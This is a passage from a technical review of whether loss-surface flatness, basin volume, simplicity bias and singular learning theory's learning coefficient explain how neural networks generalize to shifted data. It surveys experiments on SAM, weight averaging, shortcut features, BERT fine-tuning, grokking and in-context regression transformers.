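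Their DomainBed results are further evidence against flatness as the main explanation. With the same starting procedure, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 64.6% over the five datasets, and weight averaging along one run reached 66.6%. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of 20 networks reached 67.1%. An ensemble keeps its networks separate, so it has no single position in parameter space and no basin. If it can match or exceed the gain from weight averaging, that gain doesn't require a flatter solution.

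Variance is therefore the better-supported explanation for generalization to new domains, although its derivation assumes squared error and very wide networks. The direct comparison of flatness also covers only one held-out domain. Flatness may still contribute, but the results of these experiments can be explained without it.

Averaging does not help when every run learns the same shortcut. In ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label in training, and one test reverses that relation. Accuracy on this test was 10.3% with ordinary training, 10.0% with averaging along a run, and 10.6% with averaging 20 runs, while guessing would give 50%. In the formula's terms, the error is almost all bias.

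The circle-and-square network shows why flattening may not help either. On red circles and blue squares, the gradients for w₁ and w₂ are always equal, including at SAM's uphill point, so SAM changes both weights by the same amount, as ordinary gradient descent does, and can't change which is larger. Averaging the weights along the training path also leaves their difference unchanged.

### Flat solutions that memorize

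In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest solutions always generalize to test data from the training distribution. Their task, which Harwani later used to compare two networks, was to multiply the first two entries of a list of +1s and −1s. In the experiments, each list had 30 entries and the training set had 100 examples.

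Whether the flattest solutions generalized depended on small changes to a two-layer ReLU network. Without bias terms (adjustable constants added to the hidden units' inputs), all the flattest solutions generalize given enough training examples, and SAM found one that generalized perfectly. Adding bias terms allows some of the flattest solutions to memorize the training data. In that network, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution generalized much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

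The proof shows why flatness can't separate these solutions. When a network fits every training example exactly, the trace of the Hessian is

(2/n) × the sum over training examples of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. For lists of 30 entries, the trace can't be lower than 4√31, or about 22.3. A memorizing network and a general one, built much like Harwani's, both reach this minimum. The memorizing network needs bias terms, because they allow a hidden unit to respond to one training example and no other. It fails on the more than a billion lists outside the training set.

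In a third network, Wen and colleagues added a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs together. Memorizing and generalizing solutions can again both be as flat as possible, yet SAM found one that generalized almost perfectly. Low sharpness can't explain this result, so something else about SAM must lead it to a solution that generalizes.

These are small networks on an artificial task, and standard training may rarely find the memorizing solutions. Still, the result weakens any argument that flatness helps because SAM works. Schapiro and Zhao list other effects that researchers have attributed to SAM, including less noisy or more evenly learned features, and these could also affect performance on shifted data.

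*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves related limits for convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. An algorithm that follows the gradient of the worst nearby loss reaches a flat minimum but can generalize worse than ordinary gradient descent. SAM can also generalize worse, and may not reach a flat minimum.

### Sharper networks that handle corruption better

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams tested whether common training methods lead networks to flatter solutions. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each of ten random seeds, networks of the same type started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. They differed in whether training used SAM, weight decay, data augmentation or a combination.

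These methods often produced significantly sharper solutions than ordinary training, including by measures that don't change when layers are rescaled. The sharper networks often did better on both ordinary and corrupted images. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with none of these methods, flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps, but this was not true among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

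Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams illustrated their argument about tight decision boundaries by training small networks to separate two rings of points and moving the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. Similarly, a network that has learned to handle cropped and rotated images may need more precise weights than one that hasn't.

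As in Harwani's experiments, confidence may explain part of the result on photographs. Weight decay and augmentation usually leave a higher training loss, so a network trained with them can measure as sharper simply because it is less confident. Its better accuracy on corrupted images would still be real, but its sharpness would be a poor guide to what caused it.

The study covers only mild shifts, since the corruptions leave the objects recognizable. It also shows that researchers can't assume SAM has flattened a network. Cha and colleagues found that SAM's solutions were flatter than ordinary ones on PACS, but in this study they were often sharper, so an experiment on flatness has to report how flat its solutions are.

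### Position within a basin

Weight averaging provides little evidence about basin volume. Cha and colleagues plotted the training loss on planes through three points on a training path. Ordinary solutions lay near the edge of a flat region, and their average lay near its centre. If they are all in one connected low-loss region, they share a basin and its volume. If that region is also convex, straight lines from any point inside reach all of it, so exact local measurements from different solutions would give equal volumes too. The difference in OOD accuracy between the average and the ordinary solutions must then come from their positions within the basin.

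Training with SAM could in principle test whether volume matters, because SAM can lead to a different basin. Fan and colleagues found larger basins with SAM than with AdamW, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary test data. None of the experiments on shifted data described here measured basin volume. A useful next experiment would train many networks with SAM at several values of ρ, keep the learning rate fixed, and measure the volume, ID error and OOD error of each. If volume matters, then among networks with the same ρ and ID error, those with larger basins should have lower OOD error.

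## Controlled tests with shortcuts

When a network fails on sketches or on photographs from a new place, it is hard to tell which features it relied on because many things have changed at once. Researchers can find out by building training data in which several features predict the label equally well, then testing the network on images where those features predict different labels.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on images of stars and moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.

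### Training data that leave the choice open

Scimeca and colleagues used the same idea to compare features and study the solutions that rely on them. Their images can be arranged in a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The training set contains only the images on the diagonal, so each colour always occurs with the same shape, and a network can predict the label perfectly from either. Its predictions on the other images, where colour and shape indicate different labels, show which feature it uses.

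One set of images was a coloured version of DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. Its features were colour, shape, scale and orientation, with three classes each. The other set was UTKFace, a collection of about 33,000 photographs of faces, with two classes each for age, gender and ethnicity.

To score a network for one feature, they labelled the whole grid by that feature and calculated the accuracy. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because the two labels agree in a third of the combinations.

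Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random initializations. On DSprites, all three relied mainly on colour, with scores near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other features almost completely, while the ResNet also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When they let colour vary freely, so that it no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on scale instead.

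On the faces, the networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, but less strongly. None of the three scores was high enough to explain the perfect accuracy on the diagonal, so the networks probably also used an unlabeled feature.

### Three measurements in parameter space

Ordinary training on the diagonal images almost never produces an orientation solution, so Scimeca and colleagues trained on the full grid. They labelled it by orientation to get the orientation solutions and by colour to get the colour solutions, so every solution was trained on the same number of images. They then compared the ResNet solutions in three ways.

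They first measured flatness, plotting the loss on the diagonal images along two random directions from each solution. Colour solutions lay in wide, flat areas, and orientation solutions in narrow valleys. Estimates of average curvature also showed the loss rising fastest around orientation solutions. The differences were smaller on the faces, and the order didn't fully match the networks' preferences, since the loss was steepest around gender solutions even though networks preferred gender to age.

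The second measurement was the size of the basin of attraction. They moved a solution's parameters by a random step, retrained for 50 epochs on the diagonal images, and recorded how large the step had to be before the network stopped relying on the original feature. Colour solutions returned to colour even after large steps, while solutions based on other features gradually switched to colour. From largest basin to smallest, the order was colour, shape, scale, orientation, which swaps shape and scale relative to the networks' preferences. After a very large step the parameters are close to random, so this measurement partly repeats the finding that random starting points lead to colour.

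Finally, they looked for curved paths between two solutions along which the loss on the diagonal images stays near zero. Networks on these paths usually switched from one feature to the other quickly, and only once. On the path from colour to orientation, they relied on colour until close to the orientation solution. On the path from ethnicity to gender, they also relied on ethnicity for more of the path than on gender.

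Scimeca and colleagues conclude that colour solutions take up far more of parameter space. All three measurements support this, but none of them measures volume. The length of a curve doesn't show how wide the region around it is, and a step of fixed length has less effect on a network with larger weights. The orientation solutions may also be sharper because orientation is hard to learn from the full grid, not because of anything on the diagonal.

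The low-loss paths also mean that the colour and orientation solutions lie in one connected region. They share a basin, as the shape and colour solutions of the three-parameter network do, so basin volume in the strict sense can't differ between them. But the amount of the basin that follows each rule can differ, and so can the amount that can be reached in a straight line from each solution.

Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence on flatness and shifted data. Colour and orientation both predict the training labels perfectly, so a difference in ID accuracy is unlikely to explain why the solutions behave in opposite ways off the diagonal. Among these solutions, the flatter ones follow colour, whether or not colour is the right rule.

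### Why simple rules might take up more space

Scimeca and colleagues propose an explanation: colour is simpler. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this length exactly, so the researchers shrank the ResNet until it could no longer learn a feature's labels with less than 1% training error, and used the number of parameters as an estimate.

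| Feature | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The order matches the ResNet's preferences exactly. With only four features, that would happen by chance one time in 24.

The link between complexity and volume comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f, which is the function's share of total volume. They apply a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

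P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the kind of network but not on f. If a = 1 and two functions are both at the limit, the one that takes 20 more bits to describe has about a millionth of the volume.

The bound is only an upper limit, and Valle Pérez and colleagues say the argument doesn't prove that networks are biased towards simple functions, only that any bias will take this form. The evidence for the bias comes from sampling. They drew up to 10¹⁰ random parameter settings for a small ReLU network that takes seven binary inputs and can compute nearly all of the 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions of them. Some functions came up many times, and all of these had low complexity. For a convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found a similar relation between probability and simplicity, using an approximation based on infinitely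 wide networks.

A bias towards simple functions could still be a side effect of whatever makes networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by changing the strength of the bias. In networks with tanh hidden units, larger initial weights weaken it. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes than those with the stronger bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

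Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakened bias gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions can together make up most of the probability even if each one is extremely unlikely. The stronger bias nearly cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

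This matters for shortcuts because many functions follow colour on the grid but differ on other images, and their volumes add up. The bound limits each function's volume separately, so it doesn't by itself prove that colour solutions have more total volume than shape solutions. Scimeca and colleagues' measurements make a larger total volume for colour solutions plausible in their networks.

To explain what training finds, we must also assume that training reaches functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two training methods closely matched this assumption in their small network, but wrote that the question needed much more work. Peleg and Hein have since found that SGD can reach much better solutions than random sampling does. There is therefore good evidence that random networks, at least small ones, are biased towards simple functions, but it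 is less certain how much this bias affects which shortcut a network learns.

Pakman and colleagues argue that if this account is right, the volume hypothesis follows from the simplicity bias and is not a separate explanation. Solutions that generalize fill a large volume when the right rule is simple.

### When the simple rule fails

Suppose that colour solutions fill most of the low-loss region in the circle-and-square example, and that the test pictures show blue circles and red squares. The label stands for colour in one task and shape in the other.

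| Network | Test accuracy if the label means colour | Test accuracy if the label means shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, larger region | 100% | 0% |
| Shape rule, smaller region | 0% | 100% |

Both tasks have the same training pictures and labels, so anything calculated from them, including the loss, sharpness, volume and learning coefficient, is also the same. The network in the larger region does better if the simple rule still holds after the shift and worse if it doesn't, and nothing in the training data shows which will happen.

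In the DSprites experiment, for example, the same trained network scores nearly 100% on the full grid when the labels follow colour and 33.3% when they follow shape.

A study of many tasks could still find that volume predicts OOD accuracy. If the simple rule still worked out of distribution in 80% of tasks like these, networks in the larger region would average 80% OOD accuracy and the others 20%. But the result would depend on how often simple rules still work, and it would reverse in tasks chosen for their shortcuts.

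Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, show that simplicity suits some tasks better than others even without a distribution shift. They developed a way to learn a network's activation function, the function each hidden unit applies to its input, for a particular dataset. For image classification, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLUs. On 16 tabular datasets, the learned functions usually did better than ReLUs, and the most accurate networks were simple on some datasets and complex on others.

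Another test of shortcuts used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, both halves predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, but with long enough training it still relied mainly on the digit.

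So the preferred shortcut depends on the architecture as well as the data. Teney and colleagues chose the activation function using validation images in which only one half was informative, so the method needs some knowledge of the shift. In this test, they didn't measure how much of parameter space each rule occupied.

### When one feature predicts better than another

In most real datasets, a shortcut fits the training data slightly better or worse than the intended rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which rule a network will learn. The total cost of a rule is

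bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label

where N is the number of training examples and the second term is the cost of encoding the labels with the rule's help. For example, a shortcut might take 100 bits to describe and leave 0.5 bits per label, while a more accurate rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The shortcut is cheaper up to 5,000 examples, and the other rule is cheaper beyond that. If both rules predict the labels equally well, as in the diagonal training sets, the lines never cross and the simpler rule stays cheaper however much data there is.

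Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured MNIST digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. In one setting, colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than the digit's shape. As the theory predicts, networks used colour when trained on little data and shape when trained on more.

In the other setting, each image also had a small watermark from a bank of patterns. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but they were tied to the sources of the training data. A network had to memorize many patterns to use them, so the digit was the simpler rule. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of training data, then switched to the watermarks as the data increased. A preference for simplicity therefore protected them until the switch, and the additional data made them less robust.

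Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The prediction isn't fully independent of the networks, because Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length from how quickly a network learns it when no other feature is informative. They also didn't measure volume. If rules with shorter descriptions have larger volumes, their two settings are an experimental version of the colour and shape example, with the larger region holding the shortcut in one setting and the robust rule in the other.

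Networks may also prefer shortcuts because of how training proceeds. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a classifier quickly uses the shortcut to fit the examples where it works. The loss on those examples flattens, which leaves little gradient for learning the intended features, and the classifier then memorizes the examples where the shortcut fails.

A small linear model shows that this kind of preference can arise without a difference in flatness. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where shape gives x₁ = ±1 and colour gives a stronger signal, x₂ = ±3. The two always agree in training, so the loss is (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)², and all solutions on the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 have the same curvature and lie in the same basin. Gradient descent from zero changes w₂ three times as fast as w₁ and ends at (0.1, 0.3), where colour determines the output whenever the two conflict. If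 the weights are instead drawn from a standard normal distribution, colour determines the output of these conflicts in about 66% of the low-loss region, so volume also favours colour, but much less strongly than training does.

The learning rate may also affect robustness to shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies data in which the intended features always predict the training label but the shortcut predicts it only most of the time. High learning rates also tend to produce flatter solutions, so flatness could correlate with robustness in such data without causing it.

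### Which basin a network is in

A network's location in parameter space may predict out-of-distribution generalization better than the size of the region around it. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on three tasks: judging whether one sentence entails another (MNLI), recognizing paraphrased questions (QQP), and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Within each task, the copies differed only in random seed.

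For each pair of networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights, θ₁, to the other, θ₂, and measured the loss along the way. The height of the barrier between the two is

max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

with α between 0 and 1. This is the most that the loss rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends. As their measure of distance they took the highest barrier on any part of the line, and then grouped networks with low barriers between them. They call each group a basin, but by this they mean a roughly convex region. Curved paths of nearly constant loss still connect the groups, so under the broader definition they all share one basin.

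Each task had a large group and a small one. The table lists average scores. F1 and the Matthews correlation both equal 1 when every answer is correct.

| Test | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, shared words, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Questions with reordered words, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
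| CoLA, sentences from new sources, Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The two groups differ most clearly on HANS. The 12 MNLI networks in the small group behaved as if word order didn't matter, nearly always judging that one sentence followed from another with the same words. The large group did better on this test but tended to rely on a different shortcut, based on grammatical units, and did worse on the part of HANS that targets it. So neither group is more robust in general.

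Juneja and colleagues compared the networks' sharpness but not the volume of their basins. A network's position relative to the two groups accounted for about 45% of the variation in accuracy on the shared-word test, and sharpness for about 6%. A group's size here is the number of networks in it, which is closer to the size of a basin of attraction than to the volume of a low-loss region. Even this measure of size predicts generalization poorly, since the large group did better on the shared-word test but on CoLA the small group, a single network out of 48, did best on the new sources.

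Networks along the curved paths had a higher loss on HANS than those at either end, although their loss on MNLI hardly changed. Juneja and colleagues infer that the low-loss region contains many networks that rely on shortcuts, and that gradient descent finds better ones anyway. If so, volume alone doesn't determine which networks fine-tuning finds.

ID accuracy makes these results harder to interpret. On MNLI and QQP, a network's position correlated more strongly with its score on ordinary validation data than with its score on the shifted test. Juneja and colleagues reply that the two groups overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, and that networks which avoid the grammatical shortcut tend to have lower ID accuracy, so overall quality can't fully explain the results. The barriers may not be essential either, since grouping the QQP networks by the plain distance between their weights predicted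 the results on reordered questions better than grouping them by barriers.

Barriers calculated from the training loss alone predicted HANS accuracy as well as those from validation data. On QQP, networks near the middle of a group tended to stay there as training continued, so it may be possible to predict a network's shortcut before training ends. But learning how each group behaves on shifted data still requires testing a few of its members on that data.

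The groups don't always appear. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, did much better on the shared-word test and formed no clear groups. Training BERT's new final layer before fine-tuning the rest also removed most of the separation between groups.

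## Experiments with the learning coefficient

In experiments, estimates of the learning coefficient λ often change when a network switches from one way of solving a task to another. But a lower λ accompanied better performance on new kinds of data in some of these experiments and worse performance in others.

### Delayed generalization as a choice between basins

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain grokking as a move from a memorizing basin to a generalizing basin with nearly the same training loss but a lower λ. In their account, the lower λ leads the Bayesian posterior to give more weight to the generalizing basin, increasingly so as the number of training examples grows.

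The task is addition modulo a prime number p, and the network has one layer of K hidden units that square their inputs. The main experiment uses p = 53 and K = 1,024, and trains the network on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on held-out sums rose sharply. Training accuracy barely changed during this time, and the estimates used only training data. The held-out sums belong to the same task, so the experiment doesn't test generalization to shifted data.

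The trace of the Hessian followed a similar path to the estimated λ until the network generalized. After that, the estimated λ kept falling but the trace began to rise, so the solution became both sharper and more degenerate. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while making the loss steeper along the directions that still mattered.

They also derive formulas for λ. For a memorizing solution, they assume that the first layer keeps its random initial weights, which gives a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a generalizing solution, λ is K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ ranges from about 2,800 to 27,100 for the memorizing solution and is about 80,900 for the generalizing one. Taken literally, the formulas give the generalizing solution the larger λ, but the account requires it to have the smaller one.

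The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula leaves out every direction in which the first layer could change. The generalizing value is also too high for this network. It implies 161,792 independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically. At a perfect fit, a squared-error loss can have at most as many such directions as there are outputs to fit, and the 2,809 sums have only 148,877 outputs in total.

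Cullen and colleagues present the generalizing formula as a reference value that special solutions may fall below. For example, a solution that effectively uses half the hidden units would have half the λ. In their experiments, the final estimates of λ grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. Networks of every width eventually generalized, so a higher λ in a wider network didn't mean worse generalization.

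The evidence that λ is lower in the generalizing basin therefore comes from the estimates during training. Their absolute values are hard to interpret because the estimates for one trained network varied by orders of magnitude when Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's settings. They kept these settings fixed in the main experiments, so the rise and fall of the estimates is more trustworthy than the height of the peak.

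The theory doesn't predict when the switch happens, because the posterior puts more probability on the generalizing basin from the start and the number of training examples stays fixed during training. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the timing to be explained by training dynamics. They found that higher learning rates shortened the delay and were associated with a lower peak in the estimated λ. This fits their account but doesn't show that λ causes the delay.

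### A transformer that loses its general solution

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested networks on data unlike their training data. Each sequence contains 16 examples of one linear rule. An input x has eight components, and its label is t·x plus noise, where the vector t is the "task". A transformer must predict each label from the earlier examples in the sequence, without updating its parameters.

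The training sequences use a fixed set of M tasks, which Carroll and colleagues drew from a normal distribution. The OOD test uses new tasks from the same normal distribution. A transformer can solve the training problem in two quite different ways:

- Ridge regression estimates t from the examples in the sequence, with a slight pull towards zero. It makes no use of the list of training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.
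- The memorizing solution predicts with a weighted average of the M training tasks. The weight of each task is proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor has a lower expected error on the training tasks, but on a new task this one can only blend the old ones.

The difference is largest when M = 1. The memorizing solution then always predicts from the single training task, and its expected squared error on a new task is about 16, twice that of always predicting zero. After 15 examples, ridge regression has an expected squared error below 0.3 on the same task, including 0.125 from unavoidable noise.

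Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, once for each value of M. For some of these runs, the table lists the step at which OOD loss was lowest and the solution that the network resembled at the end of training.

| Training tasks (M) | Step with lowest OOD loss | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | memorizing |
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
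| 32 | 3,180 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

With 16 to 128 tasks, OOD loss first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing solution. These networks learned a method that works on new tasks and then lost it, and most of the training steps made them worse on new tasks. Three smaller transformers showed the same pattern.

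### How more training can favour the worse generalizer

To explain this, Carroll and colleagues use the free energy formula, in which each solution pays for its loss and for its λ. If L is a solution's loss and n is the number of examples, the posterior odds of ridge regression against the memorizing solution satisfy

log odds ≈ (λ_mem − λ_ridge) · log n − (L_ridge − L_mem) · n

Suppose the memorizing solution has a λ that is higher by 10 and a loss that is lower by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the penalty for its higher λ is about 69 and the advantage from its lower loss is 10, so the posterior strongly favours ridge regression. With 20,000 examples, the penalty is about 99 and the advantage is 200, so the posterior strongly favours memorizing. The preference switches at about 9,100 examples because the loss term grows with n, while the λ term grows only with log n.

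A larger M changes both terms. The memorizing solution has to store more tasks, which should raise its λ, and its advantage in loss shrinks because a large set of tasks covers the normal distribution almost as well as all possible tasks would. If the difference in λ doubles to 20 and the difference in loss halves to 0.005, the memorizing solution isn't favored until about 42,600 examples. This fits the table, where networks trained on more tasks moved away from ridge regression later. The analogy between examples and training steps is also closer here than in grokking, because each step uses new sequences.

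The measurements support parts of this explanation. As M grew, the difference in loss between the two ideal solutions shrank. The estimated λ of fully trained memorizing networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge solution first appeared. The estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. They suggest that these networks may only partly implement the memorizing solution.

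Estimates taken during training are less clear. For some of the smaller values of M between 16 and 128, λ jumped around the step where OOD loss was lowest, as one would expect if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For larger values, the jump was weak or absent. In all the networks, λ also generally declined late in training, which may have hidden the jump.

The main comparison has another weakness. The formula applies to two solutions to the same training problem, but the λ for ridge regression comes from networks trained on many tasks and the λ for memorizing from networks trained on few.

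The Bayesian rule also predicts that, for any finite number of tasks M, networks should eventually switch to the memorizing solution, because its loss is slightly lower. This prediction failed when M was 362 or more, where the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Smaller transformers stopped switching at slightly lower values of M, so limited capacity may be part of the reason. Networks may also lose the ability to reorganize late in training, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian rule. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about the cause.

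For intermediate M, the solution with lower λ did better on new tasks. For small M, the relation reversed. Storing one or two tasks is simpler than carrying out a regression, and the memorizing networks had a lower estimated λ than ridge regression, but they failed on new tasks. A low λ therefore coincided with good OOD performance only when the training data were varied enough to make memorizing more complex than regression.

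Carroll and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hoogland and co-workers, in which a similar transformer was trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. In the later stages of training, λ fell and the network got worse at extremely rare tasks with very large weights, while its behaviour on ordinary sequences stayed roughly the same.

### Comparing solutions with equal training loss

None of these experiments isolates the relation between λ and OOD error. Carroll and colleagues compare solutions with different training losses, while Cullen and colleagues use only unshifted test data. Muta and Imaizumi cite Lau and colleagues' experiments as evidence that trained networks with lower λ tend to generalize better, but that evidence also concerns unshifted test data.

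A direct test would estimate λ on the training data instead of measuring basin volume, but it would need the same controls as a volume test, including equal ID error and more than one kind of shift. The colour and orientation networks of Scimeca and colleagues would be a good starting point, since both fit the diagonal images and their behaviour on other images is known.

The training losses would have to match closely, because the estimator multiplies the average rise in loss around a solution by a large factor, about 5,450 for 60,000 examples at the setting Lau and colleagues used. If two runs end in the same region but one stops with a loss 0.01 higher, and the sampler explores the same points from both, their estimates will differ by about 55.

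Estimates of λ may also miss the patterns that matter under a shift. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break the distribution of sequences, such as text, into patterns ordered by strength. They prove that, under certain assumptions, removing the weak patterns from the data barely changes the estimate. So if only a handful of exceptions in the training data count against a shortcut, the estimate may be almost the same without them. The sampler's temperature determines how weak a pattern it can detect, so a direct test should use several temperatures.

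The assumptions behind this theorem are strict. At the settings Chen and Murfet report for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the curvature of the loss must stay below 30 everywhere the sampler goes. They found no published measurements for large transformers, but the largest curvature in a small image network was about 150. They suggest that different sampler settings could narrow the gap.

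### The dispute over singular learning theory

Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who worked with Carroll on the transformer study, argue that the local geometry of the loss governs how a network generalizes. They think patterns in the data shape the loss surface, which in turn influences which internal structures form during training. Carroll and colleagues write that this internal structure determines a model's OOD behaviour, and therefore its safety and alignment. Chen and Murfet also consider studying this geometry a promising way to interpret networks and make them safer.

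According to this argument, a change in λ can reveal that a network has reorganized, and researchers can then examine what it has learned. The argument doesn't require λ itself to predict OOD error. The temporary ridge solution involves such a change, which matters a great deal for new tasks. But in that experiment, researchers needed the OOD loss to tell whether the change was for the better.

One objection from Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, is that singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas people train networks with gradient descent. Cullen and colleagues reply that SGD with small steps and small batches approximates sampling from a version of the posterior. Their derivation depends on assuming that gradient noise is equal in all directions. Carroll and colleagues make the weaker claim that degenerate points are known to influence the path of systems that follow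 a gradient. They expect some rule like the Bayesian one to hold for training but say that nobody has found it. The networks that never left ridge regression suggest that the two rules differ in at least some cases.

Skalse also objects that the theory is asymptotic: its formulas become exact only as the amount of data, n, goes to infinity. At the thresholds researchers use, a solution with lower λ can still have the smaller basin. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the terms they leave out of the formula could change the result, especially when n is small. Those terms may be needed to explain grokking, because a tradeoff between loss and λ can't explain a move to a simpler solution with the same loss.

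His most serious objection for OOD generalization is that the theory doesn't identify which functions a network favours. Under the theory, solutions with low λ have an advantage, but someone still has to work out which functions have low λ in a given architecture. Cullen and colleagues' formulas only partly do this. Their value for the generalizing solution depends on the size of the network and the number p, and would be the same for another typical solution of that size that computed a different function. The simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues found in random networks comes closer to identifying the favoured functions, although it concerns total volume instead of λ. Even a complete list of favoured functions wouldn't show which of them are correct after a distribution shift.

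Muta and Imaizumi's work responds to the Bayesian objection. Besides their bound on the rank of the Hessian, they derive a guarantee for any network whose parameters lie close enough to a best solution, whatever method found them:

true loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here δ is the size of the neighbourhood, B is the highest possible loss in it, and L and C are constants that depend on the network and the solution. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/2B²), so a smaller margin η makes it less certain. A lower λ gives a better guarantee.

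However, the guarantee is numerically far from useful. With λ = 1,000, n = 60,000 and L = B = 1, the square-root term is about 17.5, although the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion examples. The proof also requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks, and their experiments with ReLUs didn't clearly support the bound on the Hessian's rank. Like their other results, the guarantee doesn't cover shifted data.

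One of their examples shows that λ can differ between parameter settings that generalize equally well. They calculate λ at three settings of a two-layer linear network that fit the data perfectly, and get 7, 10.5 and 7. All three settings compute the same function, so their errors are identical on any data, shifted or not.

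## Pre-trained and fine-tuned language models

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset, such as solved maths problems. One model has to handle many tasks unlike its training text, and it has a separate OOD error for each. Pre-training uses so much text that the loss on new text of the same kind is close to the training loss, so there is little gap for flatness to reduce. Flatness could still matter if, among models with the same pre-training loss, the flatter ones did better on other tasks.

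### Equal loss, different accuracy

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared language models that had equal pre-training loss on artificial text. They generated the text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model, or an existing language model with a reduced vocabulary, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss and check that their models had nearly reached it. They produced these models by continuing to train after the loss stopped falling, by using larger models, and by adding an objective designed to harm downstream performance. In most tests, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its features, for example to identify a symbol in the grammar.

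The study measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, where a lower trace means a flatter solution. On the grammar data, a model with 235 million parameters had a trace of 8.0 and reached 55.7% accuracy on one task after ordinary training, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% with the harmful objective. Increasing model size lowered the trace from 19.8 to 12.6 and raised accuracy from 40.4% to 50.5%. Longer training also lowered the trace, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 points on the hidden-state data.

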